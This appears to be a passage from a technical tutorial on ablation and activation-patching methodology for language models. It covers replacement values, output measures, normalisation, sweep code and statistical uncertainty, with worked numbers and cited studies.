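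The choice of replacement can also seem to matter more when researchers keep only certain components than when they remove them. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that when researchers removed the components they had identified as necessary for a prediction, the results of zero, mean and resample ablation were within seven percentage points of each other. When they kept only those components, the prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros and 3% with resampling. Zeros also delete components that work against the prediction, so the correct token's logit can end up higher than in the intact model. The close agreement on removal may be partly due to the measure, which can't detect further damage once a prediction has failed under every replacement.

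The choice of replacement can also change how individual components rank. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests how well single ablations identify the backup heads in GPT-2 small, which compensate when other heads fail on IOI. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the ranking scored 0.603 with zeros, 0.691 with resampling and 0.753 with means.

### Choosing a replacement and checking it with another

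Zero ablation needs no reference data and shows what happens when a component is switched off completely. *Thinking Sparks!* uses it for that purpose and interprets a large effect only as evidence that the model depends on the component under complete removal. Zero is also a natural choice for a network trained with dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training, because the later layers have been trained to handle zeros. Li and Janson note that such training also encourages components to duplicate one another's functions.

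Mean ablation is the better default for studying what a component computes from a particular prompt, because it preserves the constant part of the component's output and takes little compute. However, the mean can be a value the component never outputs. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama) describes neurons whose activations cluster around two values, with the mean in between, and proposes using each neuron's most common, or "peak", value instead. Ablating a random half of the attention neurons in Mistral 7B raised the loss from 1.89 to 2.35 with the peak value, 2.43 with the mean and 2.49 with zero.

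Resampling avoids impossible values for the component, but the value can still conflict with the rest of the prompt. In the same experiment, resampling raised the loss to between 4.52 and 5.88, although part of that increase must be due to the source of the values, which was random characters, random tokens or generated text. Resampling also needs several draws per prompt to give a stable average. Counterfactual ablation reduces the conflict and isolates one difference between two prompts, if researchers can construct well-matched pairs. Optimal ablation needs no pairs and minimizes spoofing, but researchers must fit a new constant for every component, which Mueller and colleagues found impractical for larger models.

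Repeating the sweep with a different replacement shows how much the result depends on that choice. The comparison should cover both the ranks and the sizes of the deltas. In *Beyond Importance* (2026), the first MLP of GPT-2 small ranked first for factual recall under mean ablation, zero ablation and swapping in another prompt's values, but the sizes of the effects depended on the method. A report could therefore claim that this MLP matters most without naming the replacement, but would have to name it when stating how much the MLP matters.

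Replacing a component with zeros or with means can produce effects of similar size. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 40.6 percentage points with zeros and 36.3 with means. The difference is smaller than the variation between random subsets of the problems.

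Similar results from two ablations are informative only if the ablations write different replacement values. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares zero and mean ablation on grammar tests in seven language models. In five of them, including Llama and Mistral, the accuracy drops from the two ablations correlated at 0.988 or higher, but the mean activations were within about 0.0001 of zero, so the two ablations were almost the same intervention. In GPT-2, whose means often differed clearly from zero, the correlation was 0.541. An experimenter should therefore compare the replacement values before running the second sweep.

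If zero ablation gives a much larger delta than mean ablation, the component may mainly supply something constant, or the zeros may be disrupting later layers. A ratio of 2 is a rough yardstick for comparing resample ablation with mean ablation. When a component affects the output linearly and the measure is squared error, resampling does exactly twice the damage on average, because the difference between two independent outputs has twice the variance of a single output. A ratio far above 2 suggests that later layers are reacting to misleading values. Two replacements can agree and still both understate the component's contribution, since each removes a different and uncontrolled amount of its signal.

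## Choosing the output measure and its scale

An ablated run ends with one logit for every token in the vocabulary, and the experimenter has to reduce these to a single number before subtracting the baseline. Which number they choose can decide whether two deltas look alike. In the example of the three-layer model, ablating layer 2 lowered the logit difference by 3.0 on prompt A and by 2.8 on prompt B. Suppose "Mary" and "John" are the only possible answers, so that their probabilities add up to 1. With d for the logit difference, the probability of "Mary" is

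p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

and the same ablation gives the following results.

| Output measure | A: intact → ablated | A: delta | B: intact → ablated | B: delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 6.0 → 3.0 | −3.0 | 1.0 → −1.8 | −2.8 |
| Log-probability of "Mary" | −0.002 → −0.049 | −0.046 | −0.313 → −1.953 | −1.640 |
| Probability of "Mary" | 0.998 → 0.953 | −0.045 | 0.731 → 0.142 | −0.589 |
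| Accuracy | 1 → 1 | 0 | 1 → 0 | −1 |
| Loss | 0.002 → 0.049 | +0.046 | 0.313 → 1.953 | +1.640 |
| KL divergence from the intact run | 0 → 0.039 | 0.039 | 0 → 0.887 | 0.887 |

Ablating layer 2 changes the logit difference by about the same amount on both prompts, but on prompt B it changes the probability 13 times as much and the log-probability about 36 times as much.

### What each measure registers and misses

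The logit difference has no upper or lower limit, and it does not change when both logits rise equally. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a head that boosts every name. Such a head helps the model produce a name but does not affect the choice between "Mary" and "John", so its delta is zero.

Suppose the model gives "Mary" 50%, "John" 5% and all other words together 45%. Ablating a component that had added 1.0 to the logits of both names leaves the logit difference at 2.3, but lowers the probability of "Mary" to 28% and its log-probability by 0.57. The logit difference is therefore the better measure for studying how the model picks the name, but it doesn't show this component's role in making the model produce a name at all.

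The logit difference also depends on which wrong answer is chosen. With four options, a component may help the model by suppressing an option the experimenter did not pick for the comparison. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) therefore measures the change in the correct answer's logit relative to the change in the mean logit of all four options.

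Log-probability requires specifying only the correct answer, and it responds to every competing word. Its upper limit is zero, so it hardly rises once the model is confident. Heimersheim and Nanda show this for GPT-2 medium completing a sentence about the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. As they patch later layers, the log-probability levels off after layer 17, although the model could still become more confident. Log-probability has no lower limit, and for an improbable answer it falls about as fast as the logit difference.

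The usual training loss is the negative log-probability of the actual next token, averaged over many tokens, so an ablation that makes the model's predictions worse gives a positive delta. Loss can be measured on any text without choosing answers to compare, but averaging can hide the effect of ablating a specialised component. If an ablation raises the loss by 2.0 on one token in a hundred and doesn't change it on the others, the delta is only 0.02.

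Probability has limits at both ends. For a small change in the logit difference,

Δp ≈ p(1 − p) · Δd

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5, 0.20 on prompt B and 0.0025 on prompt A. Ablating layer 3 raised the logit difference by 0.2 on A and 0.1 on B, but it raised the probability of "Mary" by 0.0004 on A and 0.019 on B. The effect is therefore larger on A in logit difference but larger on B in probability. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. Probability is still the right measure for someone who wants to know how often the model will give an answer when sampled.

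Accuracy changes only when one answer overtakes another. Ablating layer 2 on prompt A halves the logit difference but does not change accuracy. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that when many components each contribute a little, measuring accuracy may attribute the whole effect to the one that happens to push the model over the threshold. They consider accuracy a poor measure for exploring a model but a good one for confirming a finished explanation, where the question is often whether the model still gets the answer right.

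Continuous measures don't reliably predict accuracy, and the two can move in opposite directions for a single block. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) compares the effect of ablations on benchmarks with measurements taken inside the model, including how much each component shifts an early prediction read from the residual stream. These shifts did not reliably identify which ablations would harm benchmark performance.

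Some tasks have many correct answers. When a model has to complete a two-digit year that is later than a given one, *Beyond Patching* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all later years and subtracts the probabilities of all the others. It uses this probability difference where raw logits could mislead, for instance because neighbouring tokens take a disproportionate share of the probability. The result always lies between −1 and 1, which makes prompts easier to compare but brings back the floor and ceiling. It also does not cancel a shared boost. In the example with 50% and 5%, the probability difference falls from 0.45 to 0.25 although the model's preference between the names has not changed.

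### KL divergence is already a comparison

With P(t) for the intact model's probability of token t and Q(t) for the ablated model's, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL = Σ P(t) · ln(P(t) / Q(t))

summed over the vocabulary. As in Li and Janson's ablation loss gap, the baseline is zero, so the divergence is itself the delta.

The divergence is also never negative, so it doesn't show whether an ablation hurt or helped the model. If one ablation lowers the logit difference on prompt B from 1.0 to 0, the divergence is 0.11. If another raises it from 1.0 to 2.0, the divergence is 0.08, even though the model improved. In a sweep over GPT-2 small, this score wouldn't distinguish heads that lower the correct name's logit from heads that raise it.

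KL divergence's lack of a sign can be an advantage for researchers who want a circuit to reproduce the model's behaviour. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) notes that a circuit's logit difference can be larger or smaller than the full model's, and reports that its search for circuits worked better with KL divergence than with logit difference. A search that maximises the logit difference would favour a circuit that leaves out components working against the correct answer, even though those components are part of the model. Mueller and colleagues score a circuit's performance and its match to the model separately. Both scores use the logit difference, but the second measures how far the circuit's result is from the model's in either direction.

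Adding a third run as the starting point makes a signed measure possible. In their denoising experiments, Zhang and Nanda subtract the divergence between the clean and patched runs from the divergence between the clean and corrupted runs. The result is positive if the patch moved the predictions closer to those of the clean run and negative if it moved them further away. However, any departure from the clean run still lowers the score, even if it makes the model more accurate.

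KL divergence can also help when a model is rarely right. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) studies a model that passed a test of factual knowledge on only 65 of 21,919 prompts. Accuracy could hardly fall further, so the researchers measured changes in the whole distribution instead. The drawback is that KL divergence also counts changes in word probabilities that have nothing to do with the fact.

For a strong model, KL divergence and loss give similar results. If the intact model puts nearly all its probability on the actual next token, the sum has one large term, and that term is the increase in loss. In the example, the two deltas are 0.039 and 0.046 on prompt A, where the model is confident, but 0.887 and 1.640 on B. *Understanding Layer Patching in Model Size Interpolation* (2026) also found that KL divergence and perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) performed similarly for scoring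 the layers of language models, especially on classification tasks. Both did much better than a measure based on cosine similarity.

Changing the output measure does not fix every fault in an evaluation. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) scored the same pairs of circuits by KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference, keeping the prompts and ablations fixed. Under each measure, the circuit with the better score sometimes did worse on held-out behaviour.

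### Two measures, two locations in GPT-2 XL

Zhang and Nanda tested how much the measure matters for a well-known claim about factual recall. Earlier researchers had argued that a model completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" retrieves the fact in its middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject. Zhang and Nanda used 145 pairs of factual prompts and GPT-2 XL, a larger model from the same family as GPT-2 small. In one version of the experiment they replaced each prompt's subject with another (such as "The Colosseum"), and in the other they added random noise to the subject's token vectors. They then restored the clean outputs of five neighbouring MLPs at a time, at every token position.

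For each measure, they summed the effects over all layers and divided the total at the last subject token by the total at the middle subject tokens.

| Corruption | Probability | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Random noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With a swapped subject, the last token appears more than four times as important as the middle ones when measured by probability, but nearly equal to them when measured by logit difference. With noise, which position appears more important depends on the measure. The result held for other numbers of neighbouring layers, and Zhang and Nanda found that the measure had the same influence in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

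The experiment doesn't establish which ratio is correct, since nobody knows the true share of each position. The ratios probably differ because of the shape of the softmax function. A patch that brings the correct answer close to the top raises its probability far more per logit than a patch that moves it from very unlikely to unlikely, so probability exaggerates the strongest location. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of such overly sharp plots in general.

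A second experiment, on the IOI task, shows a floor effect. Head 11.10 of GPT-2 small works against the correct name, so patching its clean output into a corrupted run should lower that name's probability. When the run was corrupted by swapping the names, the probability was already down to 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads, which here meant a change below −0.027. Head 11.10 reached −0.022 and went undetected. When the run was corrupted with noise instead, the probability was 0.13, which left enough room for the same measure to detect the head. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability of the original name fell to 0.0005. Measuring probability then failed to detect either of the two heads that work against the correct name,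 while measuring the logit difference still detected both.

Zhang and Nanda therefore advise against probability and recommend the logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda also recommend it, because it is continuous, roughly linear in the residual stream, and unchanged when both answers' logits rise equally. They suggest computing several measures, since each takes little compute compared with running the model, and they trust the logit difference most when the measures disagree. The logit difference is a sensible default for tasks with a one-word answer and an obvious competitor, but it still needs a check on the separate answers to rule out false positives from general damage. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* reports the log-probabilities of both answers next to their logit difference, which makes this check possible.

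### Dividing the delta by something

Researchers often divide a delta by the baseline to compare models or tasks with different starting levels. In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) ablated parts of two Gemma-2 models and divided the drop in the correct answer's probability by its probability before ablation. Ablating the most active sparse-autoencoder features of the residual stream after the MLPs gave a score of about 0.85, a delta of about −85% of the baseline. A fall from 0.90 to 0.135 and a fall from 0.10 to 0.015 both give this score, so the baseline has to be reported too.

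Unlike a probability, a logit difference can fall by more than 100% of its baseline, because it can become negative. Dividing layer 2's deltas by their baselines gives −3.0/6.0 = −50% on prompt A and −2.8/1.0 = −280% on prompt B, where the logit difference changed sign. Since the deltas are almost equal, these percentages are far apart only because the baselines differ.

The order of averaging and dividing also matters. The mean of the two percentages is −165%, which suggests that the ablated model usually prefers the wrong name. Dividing the mean delta by the mean baseline gives −2.9/3.5 = −83%, which agrees with the mean logit difference of +0.6 after the ablation. The second calculation weights each prompt's percentage by its baseline, so prompt A counts six times as much as B. The plain mean weights both prompts equally, so B dominates the result because its small baseline produces a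 large percentage.

In patching experiments, researchers usually divide the change in score caused by the patch by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. This gives the restored fraction, which is 0 at the corrupted baseline and 1 at full recovery. The fraction is misleading when the two runs score nearly the same. If the clean run scores 0.2 and the corrupted run scores 0.1, a patch that raises the corrupted run's score by 0.3 gives a fraction of 3, or 300% recovery.

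In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found that extreme scores occurred mostly on prompts where the full model's effect was close to zero. They divided a circuit's effect by the full model's effect on the same prompt and measured how far the result was from the ideal value of 1. On one prompt about subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, a circuit of 31 connections missed by 0.267, and a larger circuit missed by about 80. The plain difference between circuit and model tended to be smaller on prompts where the model's effect was near zero, so the circuits had not failed badly there. Wu and colleagues add that part of the trend reflects a real pattern. When the model's effect is weak, its most important connections contribute much less, while the minor ones contribute about as much as before, so the connections left out of the circuit make up a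 larger share of the total.

One remedy is to drop the pairs with small denominators. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) keeps only examples where the clean and corrupted runs clearly favour opposite tokens. The results then apply only to prompts on which the behaviour is strong, so a report should give the cutoff and the number of pairs removed. A cutoff can be too low to help. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which patches models that read values off bar charts, reports that no denominator was below 0.000001. That rules out division by zero, but a denominator of 0.01 would still multiply a small fluctuation by 100.

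Another remedy is to report the delta itself, without dividing it by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) does this for a control that scrambles the words that trigger a language switch. The scrambled trigger no longer works, so the two runs nearly coincide, and a percentage of the tiny gap between them would make any fluctuation look like an enormous effect. In logits, the control stays flat at every layer.

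To get one figure for a whole dataset, researchers can divide the summed effects by the summed denominators, which gives less weight to prompts with small denominators. Wu and colleagues argue for being lenient towards such prompts. *The Validation Gap* (2025) instead averages each prompt's ratio and enlarges its circuit until the average is between 99% and 101%. This average can hide large errors, since one prompt at 150% and another at 50% also average 100%.

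Values below 0 or above 1 can be valid. A restored fraction above 1 means the patched run overshot the clean one, and a negative fraction means the patch moved the output away from the clean run's. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* leaves such values as they are. Miller and colleagues divide by the full model's logit difference alone, so a negative score there means instead that the circuit gives the wrong answer a higher logit than the right one.

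### Answers longer than one token

Many answers take several tokens, and the rest may be hard to predict from the first. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) studies models that pick out the largest of several numbers. Its patching score depends only on the leading digit, so answers that start correctly and then go wrong also count as correct. For its ablations, the paper has the model write out the whole number and compares it with the correct answer.

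A cheaper method, called teacher forcing, feeds the model a fixed answer token by token and records the probability of each token given the ones before it. The log-probability of the whole answer a, given the input x, is the sum

log P(a | x) = Σ log P(a_t | x, a_1, …, a_(t−1))

*Inside VLM Chart Reading* uses the difference between two such sums, one for the correct number and one for the number in an altered chart. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) does the same with whole responses, one that people preferred and one they did not. It replaces the activations of one layer in a base model with those of a version trained on human preferences, or the reverse, and reports how much the difference changes.

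Sankaranarayanan and colleagues score complete responses in this way because no single token can represent flattery or a writing style. They avoid using human or AI judges to find the relevant heads because judges are expensive and subjective, but they later use an AI judge to check the resulting text. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) averages the KL divergence between the intact and altered runs over the tokens of the correct answer. Using a fixed answer avoids the random variation that sampling would add.

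The summed log-probability of a response depends on its length. Suppose an ablation only lowers the log-probability of every token by 0.1. A response of 100 tokens loses 10 and a response of 20 tokens loses 2, so the difference between them shifts by 8, and the component seems to control a preference. Dividing each sum by its number of tokens removes this artefact, as does comparing responses of equal length.

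Teacher forcing also hides errors that build up, because at every step the model receives the correct earlier tokens, even those it would have got wrong. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested them on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on general knowledge. Only removing the earliest layers did much harm when they scored the models by the likelihood of given answers, but removing middle and deep layers also caused large drops when the models had to write their answers. On mathematics problems that require written reasoning, removing single layers such as 6, 23 or 35 from Qwen3-8B lowered accuracy by more than 50 percentage points in the worst cases.

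Song and colleagues conclude that likelihood scores seriously underestimate how fragile these models are. The evidence supports this for written answers, but part of the gap may come from the scoring. A model that guesses at random among four options still gets about 25%, whereas a written answer can score zero because the model repeats itself or never states its choice in the expected form. The drop in written accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that the deep layers do the reasoning.

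Ablation effects can also be hard to interpret when they are measured directly on generated text. *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (2026) removes layers from T5-base, a small summarisation model, and scores 50 summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how closely their wording follows a reference summary. Removing layer 12 lowered the score by 0.96 from a baseline of 24.94, while removing layer 11 raised it by 0.88. Changes this small need an uncertainty estimate, and a higher score may mean only that the wording moved closer to the reference.

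Sampling adds further variation. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) tests where language models prepare the rhyme of a couplet by patching one layer at a time and checking whether the generated line switches to a different rhyme. It draws 20 samples for each of 5 prompt pairs, or 100 per layer. At that rate, a sweep over the 144 heads of GPT-2 small would take 14,400 generated lines. Sweeping with teacher forcing and generating text only for the components with the largest deltas would take far less compute, but it could miss some important components. In the experiment by Song and colleagues, for example, removing deep layers did visible harm only when the model had to generate text.

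## Running the sweep and estimating the uncertainty of each difference

After choosing a baseline, a replacement value and an output measure, an experimenter can write the sweep as a short loop. The usual tool is a hook, a function attached to one part of the model. It receives that part's output during a run and can return a replacement.

```
fix a list of N prompts
for each prompt x:
    base[x] = m(unmodified model, x)

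install a hook that returns its input unchanged
for each prompt x:
    check that m(hooked model, x) - base[x] = 0
remove the hook

for each component c:
    install a hook that replaces the output of c
    for each prompt x:
        delta[c, x] = m(hooked model, x) - base[x]
    remove the hook
    mean[c] = average of delta[c, x] over all x

for each prompt x:
    check that m(unmodified model, x) = base[x]
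```

The loop keeps every delta, not just their mean, because the uncertainty estimates require the individual values. The first check catches a hook that accidentally changes something, such as the numerical precision. The last check catches a hook that stayed installed, which would have made every later run ablate several components.

The checks can give a result other than exactly zero for a harmless reason. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same model can therefore give different outputs depending on the hardware, the software and the other prompts in the batch. Running the baseline and the ablations on the same machine with the same batches removes most of this variation. Any difference that remains in the first check is the size below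 which a delta means nothing.

Neither check catches a hook in the wrong place. Huang found this error while auditing existing code for GPT-2 small. The attention block multiplies the joined outputs of its 12 heads by a matrix that mixes them. The code zeroed a head-sized slice of the result, which removed part of every head's contribution instead of one whole head. The resulting deltas had a correlation of 0.057 with those from the correct ablation, which zeroes the slice before the mixing, and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. A hook that changes nothing gives a delta of zero in either place, so Huang's code also tests that the ablation zeroes the requested head's slice at the input to the matrix and leaves the other heads' slices unchanged.

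### Layers, blocks, positions and windows

A layer's attention block and MLP can be ablated together or separately, and the results need not match. In most transformers the MLP reads the residual stream after the attention block has added its output. With zeros as the replacement, the stream after layer l is

layer skipped: z(l) = z(l−1)

attention ablated: z(l) = z(l−1) + m′(l)

MLP ablated: z(l) = z(l−1) + a(l)

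Here m′(l) is the MLP's output when its input is z(l−1) alone. It usually differs from the intact model's m(l), so ablating the attention block also changes the MLP's output. In models such as Pythia, where the two blocks run in parallel, the MLP doesn't receive the attention output of its own layer, so m′(l) equals m(l). A sweep over whole layers needs half as many runs as a sweep that ablates each block individually, but it can't separate the attention block's effect from the MLP's.

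The experimenter also chooses the token positions. Ablating a head at every position removes its whole contribution to the prompt, while ablating it only at the last token removes only what it writes there. A name mover head in the IOI task does its work at the last token. An earlier head that detects the repeated name would show little effect there and a large one at the second "John". Ablating each head at each position separately in a 15-token prompt takes 2,160 runs instead of 144. The deltas can be averaged across prompts only if each position plays the same role in every prompt.

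Ablating several neighbouring layers together takes fewer runs than ablating them one at a time, provided the windows don't overlap, and it can reveal layers that compensate for one another when only one is missing. The delta then applies to the window as a whole. If a window of five layers slides along the model one layer at a time, a single critical layer produces a plateau five windows wide, which is easy to misread as a broad important region.

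### Why pairing matters

Subtracting prompt by prompt cancels much of the variation in difficulty between prompts, which makes the mean delta more precise. With s₀ and s₁ for the standard deviations of the baseline and ablated scores, r for their correlation and N for the number of prompts, the standard error of the mean delta is

SE = √((s₀² + s₁² − 2·r·s₀·s₁) / N)

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives this formula for comparing two language models on the same questions. For 200 prompts, with a standard deviation of 3.0 in both runs and a correlation of 0.95 between them, the standard error is √((9 + 9 − 17.1)/200), or about 0.07. Treating the runs as independent would drop the last term and give √(18/200) = 0.30. A mean delta of −0.2 is three standard errors from zero in the first calculation and less than one in the second. Unpaired runs would need 20 times as many prompts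 to match the paired precision.

In practice there is no need to compute the correlation. The standard deviation of the stored deltas, divided by √N, gives the same answer.

The gain from pairing shrinks as the ablation does more damage, though large deltas rarely need a precise error estimate. If removing a layer reduces every prompt's score to the same low value, the ablated scores don't vary with the baseline scores and the correlation term is zero. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) measured the same effect with distorted images instead of ablations. Pairing reduced the standard error of the change in accuracy by about 40% for digital corruptions, but by less than 10% in the most extreme condition.

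Both formulas assume that prompts are independent, but prompts built from the same template are not. If the 200 prompts came from the 15 IOI templates and the delta depended only on the template, the experiment would contain only 15 independent observations, and the standard error would be about 0.24 instead of 0.07. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for correlations within each group. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one.

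The error of a difference can't be estimated from a single prompt. *reward-lens* swept 64 attention blocks and MLPs on one preference pair for each quality it studied, and treats the results as point estimates. Each sweep took about 30 minutes on a large GPU. The paper reports a p-value of 0.0002 for the correlation between two ways of ranking the components. That p-value was computed with the 64 components as the sample, so it doesn't show whether a second preference pair would produce the same ranking.

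### Intervals and right-or-wrong outcomes

The bootstrap estimates an interval without a formula. The experimenter draws N prompts from the original N with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all, and averages their deltas. After 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. Each draw has to keep a prompt's baseline and ablated scores together to preserve the pairing. If the prompts come from templates, the experimenter should draw whole templates instead of individual prompts.

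Miller regards bootstrapping as unnecessary for a plain mean over many questions, because the confidence interval can be computed directly from the standard error. That seems right for mean deltas. The bootstrap is more useful for quantities whose standard errors have no equally simple formula, such as the median delta or the summed deltas divided by the summed baselines.

If the output measure is accuracy, each delta is −1, 0 or +1, and only the prompts where the two runs disagree provide evidence about whether accuracy changed. Let b be the number of prompts that the intact model gets right and the ablated model gets wrong, and c the number with the reverse result. If the ablation has no net effect, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way. McNemar's test measures how surprising the split between b and c would be in that case. Kübler and colleagues use an exact, one-sided version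 to test whether compressing a model has made it worse. A sweep needs the two-sided version because ablating some components improves the score.

Suppose ablating a component lowers accuracy from 75% to 70% on 200 prompts. If 14 answers changed from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right, a paired test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.03. If 60 changed from right to wrong and 50 from wrong to right, the accuracies are the same but the p-value is about 0.39. An unpaired comparison of 75% with 70% gives about 0.26 in both cases.

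### Means that hide opposite effects

In the second case the ablation changed more than half of the answers, but the accuracy delta is only the 5 points that did not cancel. The same can happen with logit differences, for example with a head that favours whichever name comes first in the sentence. If Mary comes first in half of the prompts, ablating the head might give a delta of −2.0 on those and +2.0 on the rest. The mean is then 0 with a standard error of 0.14, so a test on the mean would not detect an effect, although the head affects the logit difference on every prompt.

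The problem is visible in the standard deviation of the deltas, which is 2.0 here, and in a plot with one point per prompt. Splitting the prompts by name order would then show where the two signs come from. Some researchers prefer the mean absolute delta or the share of answers that flipped. Neither can be negative, so random variation alone makes them positive. As Kübler and colleagues note, answers flip even when nobody has optimised the model, so the share that flipped should be compared with the flip rate between two runs of the baseline.

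### Testing many components

At a threshold of 0.05, a sweep over 144 heads that have no effect would still flag about 7 of them, since 144 × 0.05 = 7.2. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) makes the same calculation for 60 tests, which yield 3 false positives on average.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.00035 for 144 heads. With a standard error of 0.067, a head would need a mean delta beyond ±0.24 to pass, instead of ±0.13. Holm's method is slightly less strict because it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/144, the next with 0.05/143 and so on, stopping at the first failure. Both methods limit the chance of even one false positive and work when the tests are correlated, as they are when every head is tested on the same prompts.

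The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false positives among the components that pass. It sorts the p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most k × 0.05/144, and accepts the components with the k smallest p-values. This suits an exploratory sweep, where a few false positives do little harm because the experimenter will retest the candidates. Holm is the right choice for a claim about one particular head. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026), which includes head and MLP ablations in a model of gene activity, applied Benjamini–Hochberg to 95 p-values, and 63 remained significant.

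Methods based on random draws can have too few draws to meet the correction for multiple comparisons. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) compared sets of attention heads with 20 random draws each (a kind of control that a later section covers). The smallest p-value that 20 draws can produce is 1/21, or 0.048, but Holm's method over 12 settings requires the smallest p-value to be at most 0.0042. No result could have passed with fewer than 239 draws, however large the effect. A bootstrap has the same limit. With 2,000 resamples, a Bonferroni-corrected interval for 144 heads would need to cut off less than one resample at each end.

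A head that fails the test may still have an effect. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a non-significant result does not establish equivalence to zero, and correction makes such results more common. An interval from −0.7 to +0.1 includes zero but also deltas large enough to matter, so the interval belongs in the report next to the test result.

### Why the largest delta is too large

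Suppose again that no head has any effect and that each mean delta has a standard error of 0.067. If the errors are independent, the most extreme of the 144 means will typically lie about 0.19 from zero. Selecting the largest deltas also exaggerates real effects. A head ranks first partly because its effect is large and partly because the errors on these prompts happened to make it look larger, so its delta will tend to shrink on new prompts. The bias is worst when many components have similar effects and there are few prompts.

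The remedy is to choose the components on one set of prompts and measure them on another. Huang chose the five copying heads on one half of 200 prompts and measured them on the other half, where their average delta was −0.412 nats, with a bootstrap interval from −0.474 to −0.353. The rankings of all 144 heads had a correlation of 0.974 between the two halves, so the choice of prompts mattered little in this sweep.

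Splitting also reduces the number of tests, from 144 to one for each of the few heads that reach the second half. But it makes the standard error about 40% larger than with all the prompts.

### When the model samples its answers

A logit difference is the same on every run, apart from rounding, so its standard error reflects only the choice of prompts. If the model samples its answers, the outcome on a given prompt also varies from run to run. Pairing the baseline and ablated runs can't cancel this variation, because it is independent in each run.

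Generating K answers per prompt and averaging them divides this second kind of variance by K. Miller considers a case where the questions' chances of a correct answer are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Two answers per question lower the total variance of a score by a third and four lower it by half, but no number of answers can lower it by more than two thirds, because the questions still differ. The gain can be greater for a paired delta, because pairing has already removed much of the variation between questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimates that on a test of 164 programming problems, two models with about 50% accuracy must differ by 11 points to reach p < 0.05 in an unpaired comparison. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with averaged answers to between 2 and 4.

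Miller advises against setting the sampling temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely token, to reduce variation in the answers, unless the researcher wants to study the model's behaviour at that temperature. A zero temperature changes the model's average score, and it can turn a question that the model gets right 60% of the time into one that it always gets right, which moves the variance from the answers to the questions. It also doesn't guarantee identical text. Kübler and colleagues cite work in which reasoning models' accuracy differed by up to 9% between setups that should have been equivalent.

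### Three published layer sweeps

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted one layer at a time from GPT-2 and Pythia models and measured the KL divergence from the intact model on a million tokens of general text. Deleting a middle layer had little effect, but deleting the first layer severely damaged the model and left its predictions spread over many tokens. Across their experiments, which also swapped neighbouring layers, the models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy. GPT-2 was more robust than Pythia, which Lad and colleagues tentatively attribute to its training with dropout and its smaller layers.

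Averaging over a million tokens gives precise estimates, but Lad and colleagues acknowledge that it may hide effects on particular kinds of token. Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues later found such effects in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025). They zeroed each layer of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B in turn and had the models write out solutions to 1,000 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and 500 harder ones from MATH500. They ran the sweep on four variants of each model: the base model, one tuned to follow instructions, one trained on another model's reasoning, and one trained by reinforcement learning.

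Each of the eight models had its own unablated accuracy as the baseline. This matters because training changes the starting point. If a base model fell from 50% to 10% without a layer and its tuned variant from 80% to 30%, the deltas would be −40 and −50 points. Subtracting the base model's 50% from both would give −20 for the tuned variant and make the layer look half as important after training. (Comparing sizes across such unequal baselines may also require normalising them.)

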